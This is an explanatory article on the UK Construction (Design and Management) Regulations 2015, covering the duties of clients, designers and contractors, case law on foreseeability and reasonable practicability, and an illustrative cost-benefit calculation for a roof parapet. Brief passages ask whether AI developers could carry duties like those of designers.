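# Client, designer and contractor duties under the UK Construction (Design and Management) Regulations, and their use as a model for AI developers

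## Why construction law puts safety duties on people who are not on the site

The Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015 (CDM 2015) govern the management of health and safety on construction projects in Great Britain. They divide responsibility among the client who wants a structure, the designers who draw and specify it, and the contractors who build it. Many clients and designers rarely visit the site, and their decisions also affect workers who will clean, repair or demolish the structure decades later. The regulations came into force on 6 April 2015 and are the third version of a regime that began in 1995. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator for safety at work, enforces them on most sites.

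### A temporary group of firms

A construction project brings together firms that may never have met before and that part when the job ends. Suppose a company needs a warehouse. It sets a budget and an opening date, and hires an architect and an engineer. Months before building starts, they decide how high the roof will be, what its panels will be made of and where the air-conditioning units will go. A builder then takes on the job and passes much of it to smaller firms of groundworkers, steel erectors, roofers and electricians. The architect will probably never know the roofers who work at the edge of the roof, ten metres up, or the technician who comes to service the air conditioning twenty years later, but the design affects how dangerous their work is.

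Construction sites are dangerous partly because of how the work is organised. Markland, in *CDM*, a 1995 article for property developers, blamed the industry's accident record on changing workplaces and crews, conflicting work by trades that share a site, and pressure of time and cost. He put a site worker's chance of dying at work at 1 in 300, five times a factory worker's. He gave no period, and the figure is believable only as a risk over a whole working life. About half of the deaths were falls from height, and about another quarter were workers trapped by something collapsing or overturning.

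### Goals, penalties and the limit on both

The regulations rest on the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* (the 1974 Act), which aims to protect people at work and anyone else whom their work puts at risk. HSE describes its approach as goal-setting, meaning that the law sets what a dutyholder must achieve and lets the dutyholder decide how. A dutyholder, in HSE's account, is the person or organisation that creates the risk. The advantage of goal-setting is that a firm can adopt a new technique without waiting for Parliament to approve it. However, the law prescribes particular precautions for some high-risk work, and a few activities need HSE's consent before they start.

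The law enforces these goals with criminal penalties. Section 15 of the 1974 Act allows ministers to make regulations for a particular industry or hazard, and *An Analysis of Health and Safety Provisions in the NEC Contracts* explains that breaching them is an offence under section 33. Designing Buildings, in *Health and safety at work etc act 1974*, gives the maximum penalty as two years in prison and an unlimited fine. The general duties concern exposure to risk, so a firm can breach them before anyone is harmed.

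Most of these duties apply "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means that a dutyholder must take a precaution unless the money, time or trouble involved is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The 1974 Act does not define the phrase. Its accepted meaning comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a widow's claim against the state-owned operator of Britain's coal mines, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017) explains that the Coal Mines Act 1911 required a mine owner to secure the roof and sides of every "travelling road", a passage along which miners moved underground. An owner who had failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that it was not reasonably practicable to avoid the failure.

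Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" was narrower than "physically possible". The owner had a defence only if the sacrifice needed to avert the risk grossly outweighed the risk itself. HSE's inspectors follow this test, but SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that the case was a personal-injury claim and predates the 1974 Act, which leaves some room for argument about how closely a criminal court should follow it.

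HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its own staff, explains how the "reasonably practicable" test differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. An ordinary analysis recommends a measure only if its benefits exceed its costs. Under the "reasonably practicable" test, the law can require a measure even if its costs exceed its benefits, and the greater the risk, the greater the excess a dutyholder must bear. The law presumes that the dutyholder should take the precaution unless the dutyholder can show otherwise.

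Few decisions involve calculation. Inspectors usually compare a firm's precautions with recognised good practice, meaning the standards HSE accepts as satisfying the law. If a new technology has no such standards, the dutyholder must follow whatever existing practice fits, consider what more it could do, and weigh each further step against the risk from first principles. HSE accepts that some people will suffer harm even when every dutyholder has done all that the law requires.

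### What an employer's duty could not reach

Section 2 of the 1974 Act requires every employer to protect its employees, and section 3 extends that duty to other people its business may affect. Section 4 puts duties on those who control premises where other people's employees work, and section 6 puts duties on those who make or supply things for use at work.

In the warehouse example, the roofing firm owes its roofers a safe system of work. It can give them training, harnesses and guard rails, but only the architect and the client could lower the roof, specify a stronger panel or postpone the opening date, and neither employs the roofers. The wording of section 3 was arguably broad enough to cover both of them, since an architect's practice is a business and its work affects roofers. But a general duty to run one's own business safely does not specify who must tell whom about a fragile panel,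 or who must intervene when steel erectors are working directly above electricians.

CMS, in *CDM regulations time for a change*, recalled that the construction industry had previously considered safety the contractor's responsibility. According to Markland, many of the obligations introduced in 1995 had existed before, but as duties of care rather than specified legal requirements. Earlier campaigns had concentrated on what happened on site. He wrote that the new rules also addressed the time and resources that clients provide and the risks that designers build in.

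The impetus came from a European directive on construction sites, adopted by the Council of the European Communities on 24 June 1992. Each member state then had to put it into its own legislation. The preamble to *Council Directive 92/57/EEC* (1992) attributed a large number of accidents to poor coordination, particularly where several firms worked side by side or one after another. It also stated that bad design or planning before work began had played a part in more than half of all site accidents.

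For any site with more than one contractor, the Directive required the client, or a supervisor acting for the client, to appoint safety coordinators for the preparation of the project and for its execution. Whoever ran the design stage had to apply the general principles of prevention while architectural and technical choices were still open and when estimating how long the work would take. These principles are an order of preference that starts with avoiding a risk and ends with instructing workers how to cope with it. The coordinators also had to arrange for a site safety plan and a file of safety information for any later work on the structure. EU-OSHA, in *Directive 92/57/EEC*, calls the result a "chain of responsibility".

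Article 7 of the Directive prevents anyone from using that chain to pass responsibility along. A client who appoints a coordinator keeps its own responsibilities, and employers remain as answerable for their workers as they were before the Directive added dutyholders further up the chain.

### Three versions of the British rules

Member states had until 31 December 1993 to comply. Britain was fifteen months late. Ministers made *The Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 1994* on 19 December 1994, and the regulations took effect on 31 March 1995. The trade magazine Building later described them as covering everyone who can contribute to the health and safety of a project. That group is wider than the people who create a risk in the ordinary sense. It includes the client because the client controls the budget and the schedule, even though they may know nothing about building.

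The first version of the regulations, from 1994, largely excluded work for householders and jobs other than demolition on which no more than four people worked at a time, according to its *Explanatory Note*. Markland wrote that designers had no such exemption.

According to HSE's chronology of the regime, the first of its two rewrites followed a 2002 discussion paper on the industry's poor safety performance. It led to *The Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2007*, which came into force on 6 April 2007 and absorbed a separate set of 1996 rules on site conditions. An evaluation found a general improvement on the 1994 version but continuing concern about coordination, bureaucracy and how firms checked one another's competence. At the end of 2011, HSE's board decided to simplify the rules, mainly by keeping closer to the Directive's own text, and this led to CDM 2015. The *Explanatory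 Note* to CDM 2015 lists the main changes, among them the extension to all clients, including householders, and the transfer of coordination before construction to a member of the design team.

### Who the dutyholders are

CDM 2015 names five principal roles. The table draws on the regulations and on HSE's *Managing health and safety in construction* (2015), the official guidance on them.

| Role | Who it is | Who makes the appointment | When the role is active |
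|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Anyone for whom a construction project takes place | Nobody: the role comes with wanting the work done | From the first decision to the end of the project, with a duty to keep safety records available afterwards |
| Designer | Anyone who, in business, prepares or modifies a design for a structure, or has someone under their control do so | The client, or another firm that needs design work | Whenever design work happens, including changes during building |
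| Principal designer | The designer in control of the phase before construction | The client, in writing, if more than one contractor is likely | From the concept stage if practicable, for as long as the project needs the role |
| Contractor | Anyone who, in business, carries out, manages or controls construction work | The client, or another contractor | While planning and doing its own share of the work |
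| Principal contractor | The contractor in charge of coordinating safety during construction | The client, in writing, if more than one contractor is likely | From shortly before construction, to prepare the site's safety plan, until construction ends |

These roles depend on what people do, whatever their job titles. HSE's *What do I need to do?* counts architects, consulting engineers, quantity surveyors (who measure and price building work) and tradespeople who do some design as designers. A contractor who alters a specification on site is a designer for that alteration. One firm can hold several roles if it has the skills for each. On projects with more than one contractor, designers work under the principal designer's control and contractors under the principal contractor's. A business client that fails to appoint either one must carry out the missing duties itself. Householders are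 clients too, but their duties normally pass to the contractor or principal contractor.

### What the regulations cover

CDM 2015 defines a project to include all the planning, design and management that lead up to construction work as well as the work itself, so an architect's sketch made in an office is already part of the project. Its definition of a structure includes buildings, bridges, tunnels, railway lines, sewers, pipelines, masts, earthworks and fixed plant. It also includes temporary works such as scaffolds and formwork, the moulds that hold wet concrete in place.

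Construction work is similarly broad. It includes alteration, fitting out, repair, redecoration and demolition, clearing and excavating a site, assembling prefabricated parts, and installing fixed services such as gas, electricity and computer cabling. Cleaning a structure counts if it involves high-pressure water or toxic substances. Site surveys and mining do not count. As a rule of thumb, HSE's *Maintenance work* (2015) treats a doubtful task as construction work if it looks like construction work, needs construction skills and uses construction materials. Carr, in a blog for UK Construction Media, says that the regulations cover replacing a light fitting but not changing the lamp.

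The rules cover small jobs as well as large ones. HSE's *Small builder* says that CDM 2015 applies to all the work of a general builder who does only minor commercial and domestic jobs, though a short, simple safety plan will usually be enough. The only exception is for householders who do the work themselves, which HSE's *Summary of duties under Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015 (CDM 2015)* classes as DIY. Some formalities depend on the size of the job. If there is more than one contractor, the client must appoint a principal designer and a principal contractor. The client must also notify the regulator if the project will last more than 30 working days with more than 20 people at work at once, or if it will take more than 500 person-days in total. Ten people working five days a week for eleven weeks would exceed the 500-day limit.

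A company that trains an AI model also makes early choices that affect other people later, often after a second firm has built the model into a product and a third has started using it. Construction law long left the people on site to deal with the effects of such choices, but it now places a duty on designers as well. Whether AI developers should have the same duty depends on what it requires of designers and how well it has worked.

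## The designer's duty to remove foreseeable risks

Regulation 9 of CDM 2015 sets out a designer's duties, roughly in the order in which design work proceeds. First, a designer must not start work on a project until satisfied that the client knows its own duties under the regulations. This requirement is not limited to what is "reasonably practicable". A client who has never built anything may not realise that it has legal duties. HSE's guidance says that designers can explain them in ordinary early meetings, with more advice for an inexperienced client or a complex project. The principal designer, if there is one, normally informs the client, and the other designers can ask for confirmation.

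The central duty, in regulation 9(2), requires designers to eliminate foreseeable risks to certain groups of people, so far as is reasonably practicable, whenever they prepare or modify a design. They must take into account the general principles of prevention and the pre-construction information, which is the safety-related information about the site and project that the client has or can reasonably find out. For example, if a survey has found asbestos in a wall, an engineer may be able to route new pipes elsewhere. One of HSE's examples is a window that people can clean from the inside, which removes the need for a ladder.

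If a designer cannot eliminate a risk, regulation 9(3) requires them to reduce it or, if that is not possible, control it as the design develops, again so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE suggests lighter paving, which causes fewer back injuries, and a layout that leaves room for barriers between pedestrians and vehicles. The designer must also tell the principal designer about these risks and make sure that appropriate information goes into the health and safety file, the record for whoever later maintains, alters or demolishes the structure.

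Regulation 9(2) requires designers to eliminate a risk only where this is reasonably practicable, but the duty in regulation 9(3) to reduce or control a risk applies where elimination is "not possible". Read literally, the two paragraphs impose no duty for a risk that a designer could eliminate only at a grossly disproportionate cost. The drafters surely did not intend this gap. HSE reads the paragraphs together, so a designer must reduce or control a risk if eliminating it is not reasonably practicable.

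Finally, regulation 9(4) requires designers to take all reasonable steps to supply enough information with the design for clients, contractors and other designers to meet their own duties. HSE asks for information about "significant" risks, which are not necessarily the greatest risks but those that are unusual, hard to manage or not obvious to the people doing the work. For example, roofers don't need to be told that they will be working at height, but steel erectors need to know if a column is unstable in wind until it is braced. Building magazine reported that a court fined the steelwork designer Conder Structures after it failed to pass on a warning of that kind.

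According to HSE, the designer's duties apply from the earliest stages of a project, including competition entries, feasibility studies and bids for grants, whether or not the project has funding or planning permission. HSE accepts that designers must consider safety at this stage alongside cost, appearance, environmental impact and whether the building will do its job, so safety does not automatically override everything else.

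### Whom the duty protects

Regulation 9 covers risks to three groups:

- people who carry out construction work or whom the work may affect, such as neighbours and passers-by
- people who maintain or clean a structure
- people who use a structure designed as a workplace

Construction work includes demolition, so the architect of the warehouse owes a duty to the crew that will eventually take it down.

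The list in regulation 9 leaves out people who simply live in a finished home. If an architect designs a dangerously steep staircase for a house, the duty covers the carpenter who builds it and the decorator who later repaints the stairwell, but not the family that uses it every day. If the staircase were in an office, the duty would cover everyone who worked there. The duty also covers residents while building work is going on around them, and the regulation's wording is wide enough to include a householder who cleans the gutters.

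It is less clear whether the designer's duty covers customers and other visitors to a workplace. A shopper arguably uses "a structure designed as a workplace", but HSE's guidance refers to those who use the building as a workplace, which suggests staff. An employer's general duty to people it does not employ, in section 3 of the 1974 Act, may fill some of these gaps.

### Who counts as a designer

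The definition of a designer is broad mainly because "design" covers more than drawings. In *The Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015*, it also includes calculations, specifications and bills of quantities (lists of the materials and work for a job). A specification can be a single line naming a paint or an adhesive.

Many people therefore design without thinking of themselves as designers. CITB, the construction industry's training board, gives as examples a client or contractor who specifies a roof system, decides the size of joists or selects a type of window. HSE's *Are you a designer?* adds an electrician who plans the layout of an installation. *Construction (Design and Management)* (2024), a guide for inspectors at the nuclear regulator ONR, warns people who help to compare design options to check the definition so that they do not inadvertently take on a designer's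 duties.

HSE says that a public official who demands more than the law requires may become a designer. Its example is an official who insists, without any basis in planning law or policy, that a flat roof have no edge protection. A planning officer who only tells an architect what the law requires is not a designer, and the architect has to treat the requirement as a constraint.

The definition also covers a firm that arranges for someone under its control to produce a design. An early case depended on that wording. Paul Wurth SA had contracted to design and install a plant at the Port Talbot steelworks that turned slag into a kind of sand. It engaged a second firm to produce detailed drawings from its design, and the second firm ordered a conveyor from a third. The third firm's drawing omitted a locking pin. Paul Wurth received the drawing for approval and commented on it, but did not notice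 the omission. In September 1997 the conveyor fell and killed a man who was helping to install it.

In *R. v Paul Wurth SA* (2000), the Court of Appeal quashed Paul Wurth's conviction under the 1994 regulations. The duty applied to "any design he prepares", and the judges held that approving a drawing was not preparing it. They declined to read "prepares" more broadly because the regulation carried criminal penalties. Ministers responded by amending the regulations the same year, as *Designer duties made clear in new CDM regulations* (2001) reported. CDM 2015 now treats a firm as having prepared any design that a person under its control prepares, but it still does not mention approval. A firm that only checks an independent supplier's drawing may therefore not owe the duty for that drawing, unless it changes the design or controls the supplier.

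#### Standard products

Someone who designs a product, or a mechanical or electrical system, counts as a designer only if it is "intended for a particular structure". Under HSE's guidance, whoever selects a product for a project is a designer and must consider the health and safety problems that its use could cause. If the product is purpose-built, the person who writes the specification is a designer, and so is a manufacturer that develops the detailed design. According to CITB, a manufacturer that supplies standardised products for use in any project is not a designer.

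A manufacturer that sells a ventilation unit from its catalogue does not know whether the unit will stand in a yard or two metres from the edge of a roof. The engineer who chooses the unit for the warehouse knows this or can find out, and so carries the designer's duty for that choice. If the engineer orders a unit made specially for that roof, the manufacturer that works out its details also becomes a designer.

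This arrangement puts the duty on the person who can see how the product and the building will fit together, but the engineer may know little about the inside of the unit and cannot change it. The manufacturer still has a supplier's duty under section 6 of the 1974 Act, which is outside CDM 2015. A general-purpose AI model looks more like the catalogue unit than the purpose-built one, because many firms can adapt it to uses its developer did not choose.

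#### Designs from abroad

A British regulator would have difficulty enforcing regulation 9 against an engineer in another country, so regulation 10 makes someone else responsible when a design comes from outside Great Britain but is for construction work within it. If the person who commissioned the design is established in Great Britain, they must ensure that it complies with regulation 9. Otherwise, the client for the project must do so.

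A British contractor that orders steelwork drawings from an office in India must make sure that the office has dealt with foreseeable risks as regulation 9 requires. The contractor cannot excuse a failure by saying that British law did not bind the people who made the drawings. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) considers this duty for overseas designs particularly relevant to new nuclear power stations, whose reactor designs go through a regulatory assessment before construction.

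Regulation 10 exempts householders, so if a householder directly commissions plans from an architect abroad, the regulation makes nobody responsible for those plans. The British builder would still have a contractor's duties, and would also have a designer's duties if they changed the plans.

### The general principles of prevention

The principles that a designer must take into account come from a schedule to the *Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999*, which apply to all industries. There are nine, in this order:

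1. Avoid risks.
2. Evaluate the risks that are unavoidable.
3. Combat risks at source.
4. Adapt the work to the individual, through the design of workplaces and the choice of equipment and methods, especially to relieve monotony and work at a fixed pace.
5. Adapt to technical progress.
6. Replace what is dangerous with something safe or less dangerous.
7. Develop a coherent prevention policy that takes in technology, the organisation of work, working conditions, social relationships and the working environment.
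8. Give measures that protect everyone priority over those that protect one person.
9. Give employees appropriate instructions.

The list works as an order of preference mainly in its first and last entries. The entries on technical progress and overall policy are more like standing advice than steps in a sequence. Some of the principles also fit an employer better than an architect. For construction, HSE summarises the principles as avoiding risks where possible, evaluating those that remain, and controlling them at source with proportionate measures.

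The eighth principle has the most obvious effect on a roof. A guard rail protects everybody who goes up there, including someone who is tired, untrained or in a hurry, while a harness protects only the person who wears it, and only if they clip it to something strong enough. A designer who relies on harnesses makes the roof's safety depend on every later visitor using one correctly.

The strength of the designer's duty has changed since 1994. The first regulations required designers to give "adequate regard" to the need to avoid foreseeable risks. The 2007 version required them to avoid such risks by eliminating hazards and then reducing the risks from any that remained. A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as a moving lorry, and the risk is that it hits someone. Under CDM 2015, the duty applies to the risks themselves. A designer who thinks carefully about a risk but leaves it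 in the design has not complied if there was a reasonably practicable way to remove it.

### What counts as foreseeable

CDM 2015 does not define "foreseeable". Most of the courts' guidance on its meaning comes from cases under the general duties in the 1974 Act, which do not use the word.

One prosecution followed the death of a nine-year-old boy in 2006 at a new block of flats with electric gates. He leaned through a 160-millimetre gap between one gate and its pillar and pressed the exit button on the back of the pillar. The gate opened and crushed him. The trial judge stopped the section 3 case against EGS, the small firm that had installed the electrical components, because he thought the prosecution could not show that the risk was foreseeable. A director of a major equipment supplier had said that installers commonly put the button there. HSE's specialist agreed that no standard prohibited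 this, although he thought the button should have been at least 850 millimetres from the gate or pillar.

In *R. v EGS Ltd* (2009), the Court of Appeal reversed that decision. Under section 3, the prosecution had to prove only that the risk was more than trivial or fanciful, not that anyone could have foreseen it, because a risk is a danger that exists whether or not anyone has noticed it.

Two years later the same court was less strict in two cases, one about a worker trapped in a sweet-making machine and the other about a litter-picker killed when a lorry struck his colleague's van. Veal, a solicitor whose firm acted in the cases, reported in *Controlled risks* that the court now considered foreseeability relevant to whether a real risk existed. Foreseeability also affected what was reasonably practicable, since nobody can take steps against a danger they could not foresee. But the court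 added that employers must "think deliberately about things which are not obvious". Veal concluded that employers need do nothing about wholly unforeseeable risks, but doubted that many risks are wholly unforeseeable.

Regulation 9 uses the word "foreseeable", so a prosecutor presumably has to show that a competent designer could have anticipated the risk. The practical difference from section 3 may be small. A designer cannot claim that a danger was unforeseeable merely because they had not thought of it or no published standard mentioned it.

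The clearest case about a designer arose from a security measure. After the 2007 terrorist attack on Glasgow Airport, British airports had to keep vehicles at least 30 metres from their terminals where practically possible. C-T Aviation Solutions, a small engineering firm, redesigned the roads at Luton Airport and moved the passenger drop-off area. People who used to walk straight into the terminal now had to cross an access road. In May 2009 a lorry killed a 79-year-old passenger on the new crossing. The driver said she had been in his blind spot.

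The prosecution criticised the crossing for being two metres wide, narrower than the design had specified, and for having no lines to make vehicles stop further back. It also criticised the opening in the railings, which was 1.9 metres wider than the crossing, so people could step into the road beside it. Together, these features let a pedestrian enter the road where a waiting lorry driver could not see them. The firm argued that society tolerates collisions at crossings as a part of everyday life, and that this crossing was typical of its kind.

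In *C-T Aviation Solutions Ltd v Regina (Health and Safety Executive)* (2015), the Court of Appeal upheld the firm's convictions under section 3 and the 2007 designer's duty. The jury had to consider the specific crossing, in its actual location and with the features the firm had given it. The judges also saw force in the prosecution's warning that comparing a design with other poor ones could lead to a "race to the bottom". The appeal concerned only whether there was a real risk, which both sides accepted was necessary for both convictions, so the court did not have to decide what the word "foreseeable" adds.

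Under HSE's guidance, designers can usually ignore insignificant risks and those that come with any routine building work, unless their design makes them worse. An architect need not analyse the danger of using a hammer, but should consider it if the design requires someone to use one while lying on a fragile roof. HSE also encourages designers to consult contractors, who may know about dangers that designers would find hard to spot.

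HSE judges designers by what was reasonable when they prepared the design. If doctors discover in 2040 that an approved insulation material causes disease, the discovery does not make the designer who specified it in 2026 guilty of an offence. Anyone who modifies the design after that must take the discovery into account. But regulation 9 does not require the original designer to warn the owner of a finished building, because the duty to eliminate risks applies only while someone is preparing or modifying a design.

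### How much a designer must spend: plant on a flat roof

Suppose the architect of the warehouse puts its ventilation plant on a flat roof with no edge protection. A technician will visit 12 times a year for 40 years. A parapet, a low wall around the roof, would cost £12,000 and prevent falls. Suppose each visit without the parapet carries a 1 in 200,000 chance of a fatal fall, and preventing a death is worth £2 million. All these figures are illustrative.

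The 480 visits carry a combined risk of 480 ÷ 200,000, or 0.0024 deaths. If the parapet removes all of that risk, its benefit is 0.0024 × £2 million, or £4,800. The cost is 2.5 times the benefit, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the parapet.

The legal test asks whether the cost is grossly disproportionate. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's position, gives the test as a formula. A measure is not worth taking if

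costs ÷ benefits > DF

where DF is the disproportion factor, the number of pounds that a dutyholder must be willing to spend for each pound of benefit. With a factor of 2, the designer can leave the parapet out. With a factor of 3, the designer must include it.

No statute or court has fixed that number. HSE says in its principles for cost-benefit analysis that it has no formula for deciding when disproportion becomes gross and that its inspectors must judge each case. It does record some rules of thumb from its evidence to the 1987 public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station: a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. A technician is a worker, so 3 is the natural figure to use, although it comes from the nuclear industry and has no special authority for work on a warehouse roof.

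HSE also expects the factor to rise with the risk to the individual. Twelve visits a year to this roof carry an annual risk of about 1 in 17,000. A technician who made 200 visits a year to similar roofs would face an annual risk of 1 in 1,000. A designer who looked at only one building would easily miss this higher risk.

#### Changing the assumptions

The £2 million figure is slightly out of date. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost to society of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. About three-quarters of that is a monetary value for the loss of life, and the rest covers financial costs such as lost output. With the newer figure, the parapet's benefit rises to £5,434 and the ratio falls to 2.2.

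HSE estimates that employers bear only a small part of that cost, £111,200 per death. If a business that employed its own technicians counted only its own losses, the parapet would be worth £267 to it and would cost 45 times that. A building owner who used an outside maintenance firm might not bear even those losses. The legal test counts the harm to the technician in full, so it can require a precaution that no one who controls the budget has a financial reason to buy.

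Falls also injure people without killing them. Suppose that for every fatal fall there are ten that keep someone off work for at least a week. HSE values the average injury with that much time off at £45,600, so preventing these injuries would add £1,094 to the benefit. The true figure might well be higher, since a fall from a roof is probably worse than the average injury, and HSE tells users to consider adjusting its averages.

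Discounting has the opposite effect. The client pays for the parapet now, but its benefits arrive over 40 years, and economists give later benefits less weight. HSE follows the Treasury's general rate of 3.5% a year, but uses an effective rate of 1.5% for health and safety benefits because people value safety more highly as they become richer. HSE's *Cost-benefits detailed analysis*, on proposed changes to accident reporting, uses the same two rates. The table shows how much these choices matter. For simplicity, it keeps the rate constant for all 40 years, although HSE recommends lower rates after the first 30.

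| Assumptions | Benefit of the parapet | Cost ÷ benefit |
|---|---|---|
| £2 million per death, no discounting | £4,800 | 2.50 |
| HSE's current value per death, no discounting | £5,434 | 2.21 |
| HSE's value, plus ten serious injuries per death | £6,528 | 1.84 |
| HSE's value, deaths only, discounted at 1.5% | £4,064 | 2.95 |
| HSE's value, deaths and injuries, discounted at 1.5% | £4,882 | 2.46 |
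| HSE's value, deaths only, discounted at 3.5% | £2,901 | 4.14 |

With a disproportion factor of 3, the designer must provide the parapet in every case except the last, which uses the wrong discount rate for safety benefits. With a factor of 2, only the third case requires it. The result is just as sensitive to the chance of a fall, which is the hardest number to estimate. Every ratio in the table would halve if the risk per visit were 1 in 100,000 and double if it were 1 in 400,000. HSE wants dutyholders to test their assumptions like this, particularly when they use a calculation to argue against a precaution.

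Savings can change the answer too. HSE's guidance for inspectors of major industrial hazards, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, deducts any savings to the dutyholder from the cost before comparing it with the benefits. Without a parapet, the technician may need a harness or a second person on each visit. If that cost £50 a visit, the parapet would save £600 a year. Over 40 years, discounted at 3.5%, that would come to about £12,800, which is more than the parapet costs.

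#### Moving the plant instead

Regulation 9 requires the designer to try to eliminate the risk of working on a roof before controlling it with a parapet. In a very similar example, HSE's guidance suggests first asking whether air-conditioning plant could go at ground level, so that nobody has to work at height to install or maintain it. It suggests enclosing the plant or putting a barrier around the roof only if the answer is no.

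At the concept stage, moving the plant may mean little more than moving a rectangle on a drawing. If longer ducts added £500 to the cost, that would be less than a tenth of the £5,434 benefit, and no plausible disproportion factor would justify leaving the plant on the roof. Six months later, leaving it there might be justified, because the engineer would have sized the roof beams for the plant and the client might have sold or paved the space beside the building. Ground-level plant can also bring problems, such as noise and passing lorries, and someone may still have to climb up to clear the gutters. But a designer can often find a cheap solution by raising the question early, when the parapet is less likely to be the only affordable option.

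HSE does not expect most designers to do calculations like these. It wrote its cost-benefit principles for its own inspectors and says it would not expect the average dutyholder to look at them. A calculation becomes useful when good practice does not exist, is out of date or does not clearly apply. Even then, a simple comparison of costs and benefits may be enough. HSE reserves more rigorous analysis for major health and safety issues.

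HSE does not accept cost-benefit analysis as the sole argument for leaving out a precaution or as a way to undermine existing standards. In court, section 40 of the 1974 Act would require the designer to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. A designer who had left out the parapet because of a ratio of 2.5 would have to defend an invented fall rate and a disputed multiplier against HSE guidance that had suggested a barrier around the roof.

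## The client's duties and the choice of competent people

The architect of the warehouse can draw a parapet around the roof, but the client decides whether to fund it. The client also sets the opening date, which may determine whether the electricians can wait until the steel erectors have finished overhead. HSE's *Are you a commercial client?* (2024) says clients have duties because they control the budget and timetable and choose the designers and contractors. A commercial client is anyone who has construction work done in connection with a business, whether or not the business makes a profit. CITB gives schools, retailers and landlords as examples.

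Clients do not need to know how to build. HSE accepts that most clients are not experts, particularly those who rarely commission construction work, and so does not expect them to take an active part in managing it. The regulations attach duties to decisions that every client makes anyway. A head teacher who cannot check an engineer's calculations can still ask whether the summer holiday is long enough to replace the school's roof safely, and can postpone part of the job if it is not.

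### What the client must arrange

Regulation 4 requires the client to make suitable arrangements for managing the project, including enough time and other resources. The arrangements must ensure that contractors can do the work without risks to anyone's health or safety, so far as is reasonably practicable. They must also ensure that workers have the welfare facilities listed in a schedule to the regulations, such as toilets. Regulation 4 does not limit this second requirement to what is reasonably practicable.

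In its guidance, HSE asks clients to make arrangements in proportion to the project. The client should make clear who is responsible for what, how the firms will communicate, and how it will check their performance. The client can do this in a written brief with a realistic budget and timetable.

The client must also maintain and review the arrangements throughout the project. Suppose the steel for the warehouse arrives three weeks late and the client refuses to move the opening date. Trades that were going to work one after another may have to share the same space, so the original timetable may no longer be suitable. HSE suggests setting milestones for checking progress and safety standards, and says that clients of larger projects may want an independent review.

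The client is more strictly responsible for some duties of the firms it appoints than for the rest. It must "ensure" that a construction phase plan exists before building starts and that the principal designer prepares a health and safety file. For the other duties of the principal designer and principal contractor, it must take "reasonable steps" to ensure compliance, for example by asking about them at progress meetings. A client is therefore in breach if building starts without a plan, even if it asked for one repeatedly, but not necessarily if the principal contractor neglects its other duties despite reasonable checks.

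Some projects have several clients, such as a developer and the retailer that will occupy the building. They can agree in writing that only one or some of them will count as clients under the Regulations. The others must still cooperate and hand over any relevant information they hold. If it is unclear who the client is, HSE looks at who started the project, who makes the final decisions and who appoints the designers and contractors. Until the possible clients agree, HSE may treat all of them as having the client's duties.

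### Appointments and the default rule

Regulation 5 requires a client to appoint a principal designer and a principal contractor in writing whenever it is reasonably foreseeable that more than one contractor will work on the project. Subcontractors count, so a client who hires one builder will usually need to make both appointments if the builder is likely to bring in a roofing firm. The client must make them as soon as is practicable, and always before construction starts.

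A business client that fails to appoint a required principal designer or principal contractor must perform that role's duties itself, even if it lacks the necessary skills. A school that has never built anything could therefore become responsible for coordinating the safety of a design.

This rule prevents a client from escaping responsibility by leaving a post empty. It protects workers much less if the client does not know about it, because then nobody may be coordinating the work. Wustemann (2026), in *CDM 2015*, an article for the safety charity RoSPA, reports that many organisations are unclear about when they take on these roles. Even local authorities struggle, particularly with jobs that do not look like full-scale construction, such as installing a chiller or mending a wall.

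### When to notify the regulator

The client must notify HSE, or the rail or nuclear regulator on the sites they cover, if the construction work is planned either to last more than 30 working days and have more than 20 people working at once at any point, or to take more than 500 person-days.

| Planned work | Working days | Most people at once | Person-days | Must the client notify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
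| 11 people for 40 days | 40 | 11 | 440 | No |
| The same job, with 11 extra people for one day | 40 | 22 | 451 | Yes, under the first threshold |
| 25 people for 20 days | 20 | 25 | 500 | No, because the total does not exceed 500 |
| 30 people for 17 days | 17 | 30 | 510 | Yes, under the second threshold |

A site with 21 people on it every day would pass 500 person-days on day 24. The first threshold therefore makes a difference only for longer jobs that are usually quiet but have a busy period. Weekends and bank holidays count if work is likely on those days. Six weeks of Monday-to-Friday work is exactly 30 days, so a single Saturday would take it over the limit.

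If a job grows past a threshold after it has started, the client must notify the regulator then. The client can ask someone else to submit the form. Wustemann says that clients are often vague about the thresholds and about who should notify the regulator. Under CDM 2015, the thresholds trigger only the notice and the duty to display it on site, although his article describes them as a trigger for "enhanced duties". HSE stresses that the rest of the regulations apply whether or not a project is notifiable.

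### Checking competence from both sides

Clients who know little about building depend on the people they choose. Regulation 8 requires designers and contractors to have the skills, knowledge and experience to do their work safely. An organisation also needs "organisational capability", which HSE defines as policies and systems that set acceptable safety standards, and the people and resources to meet them.

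Whoever appoints a designer or contractor, including a builder who hires a roofer, must take reasonable steps to check these things, and the designer or contractor must refuse the work if they fall short. The duty on the person accepting the work is stricter, because a firm that overestimated its own abilities has breached it even if the mistake was sincere. A client may have complied if it made sensible enquiries and was misled by convincing but false references.

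Demanding more of the firm makes sense because it knows its own limits better than a client can. But the firm has a financial reason to accept the work, and an inexperienced client may not know what to ask. Gooding, a director of 5d Compliance, writes that HSE's 2026 review of CDM 2015 received reports of inadequately qualified people selling cheap principal designer services after brief training courses. In such cases, both the firm's check on itself and the client's check on the firm have failed.

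HSE recommends that clients first ask about an organisation's general capability and then, just before appointing it, about its experience and record with the risks of the particular project. The client for the warehouse might ask a roofing firm how it has handled fragile panels on other buildings. HSE warns against excessive or duplicated paperwork, which can distract everyone from managing the risks.

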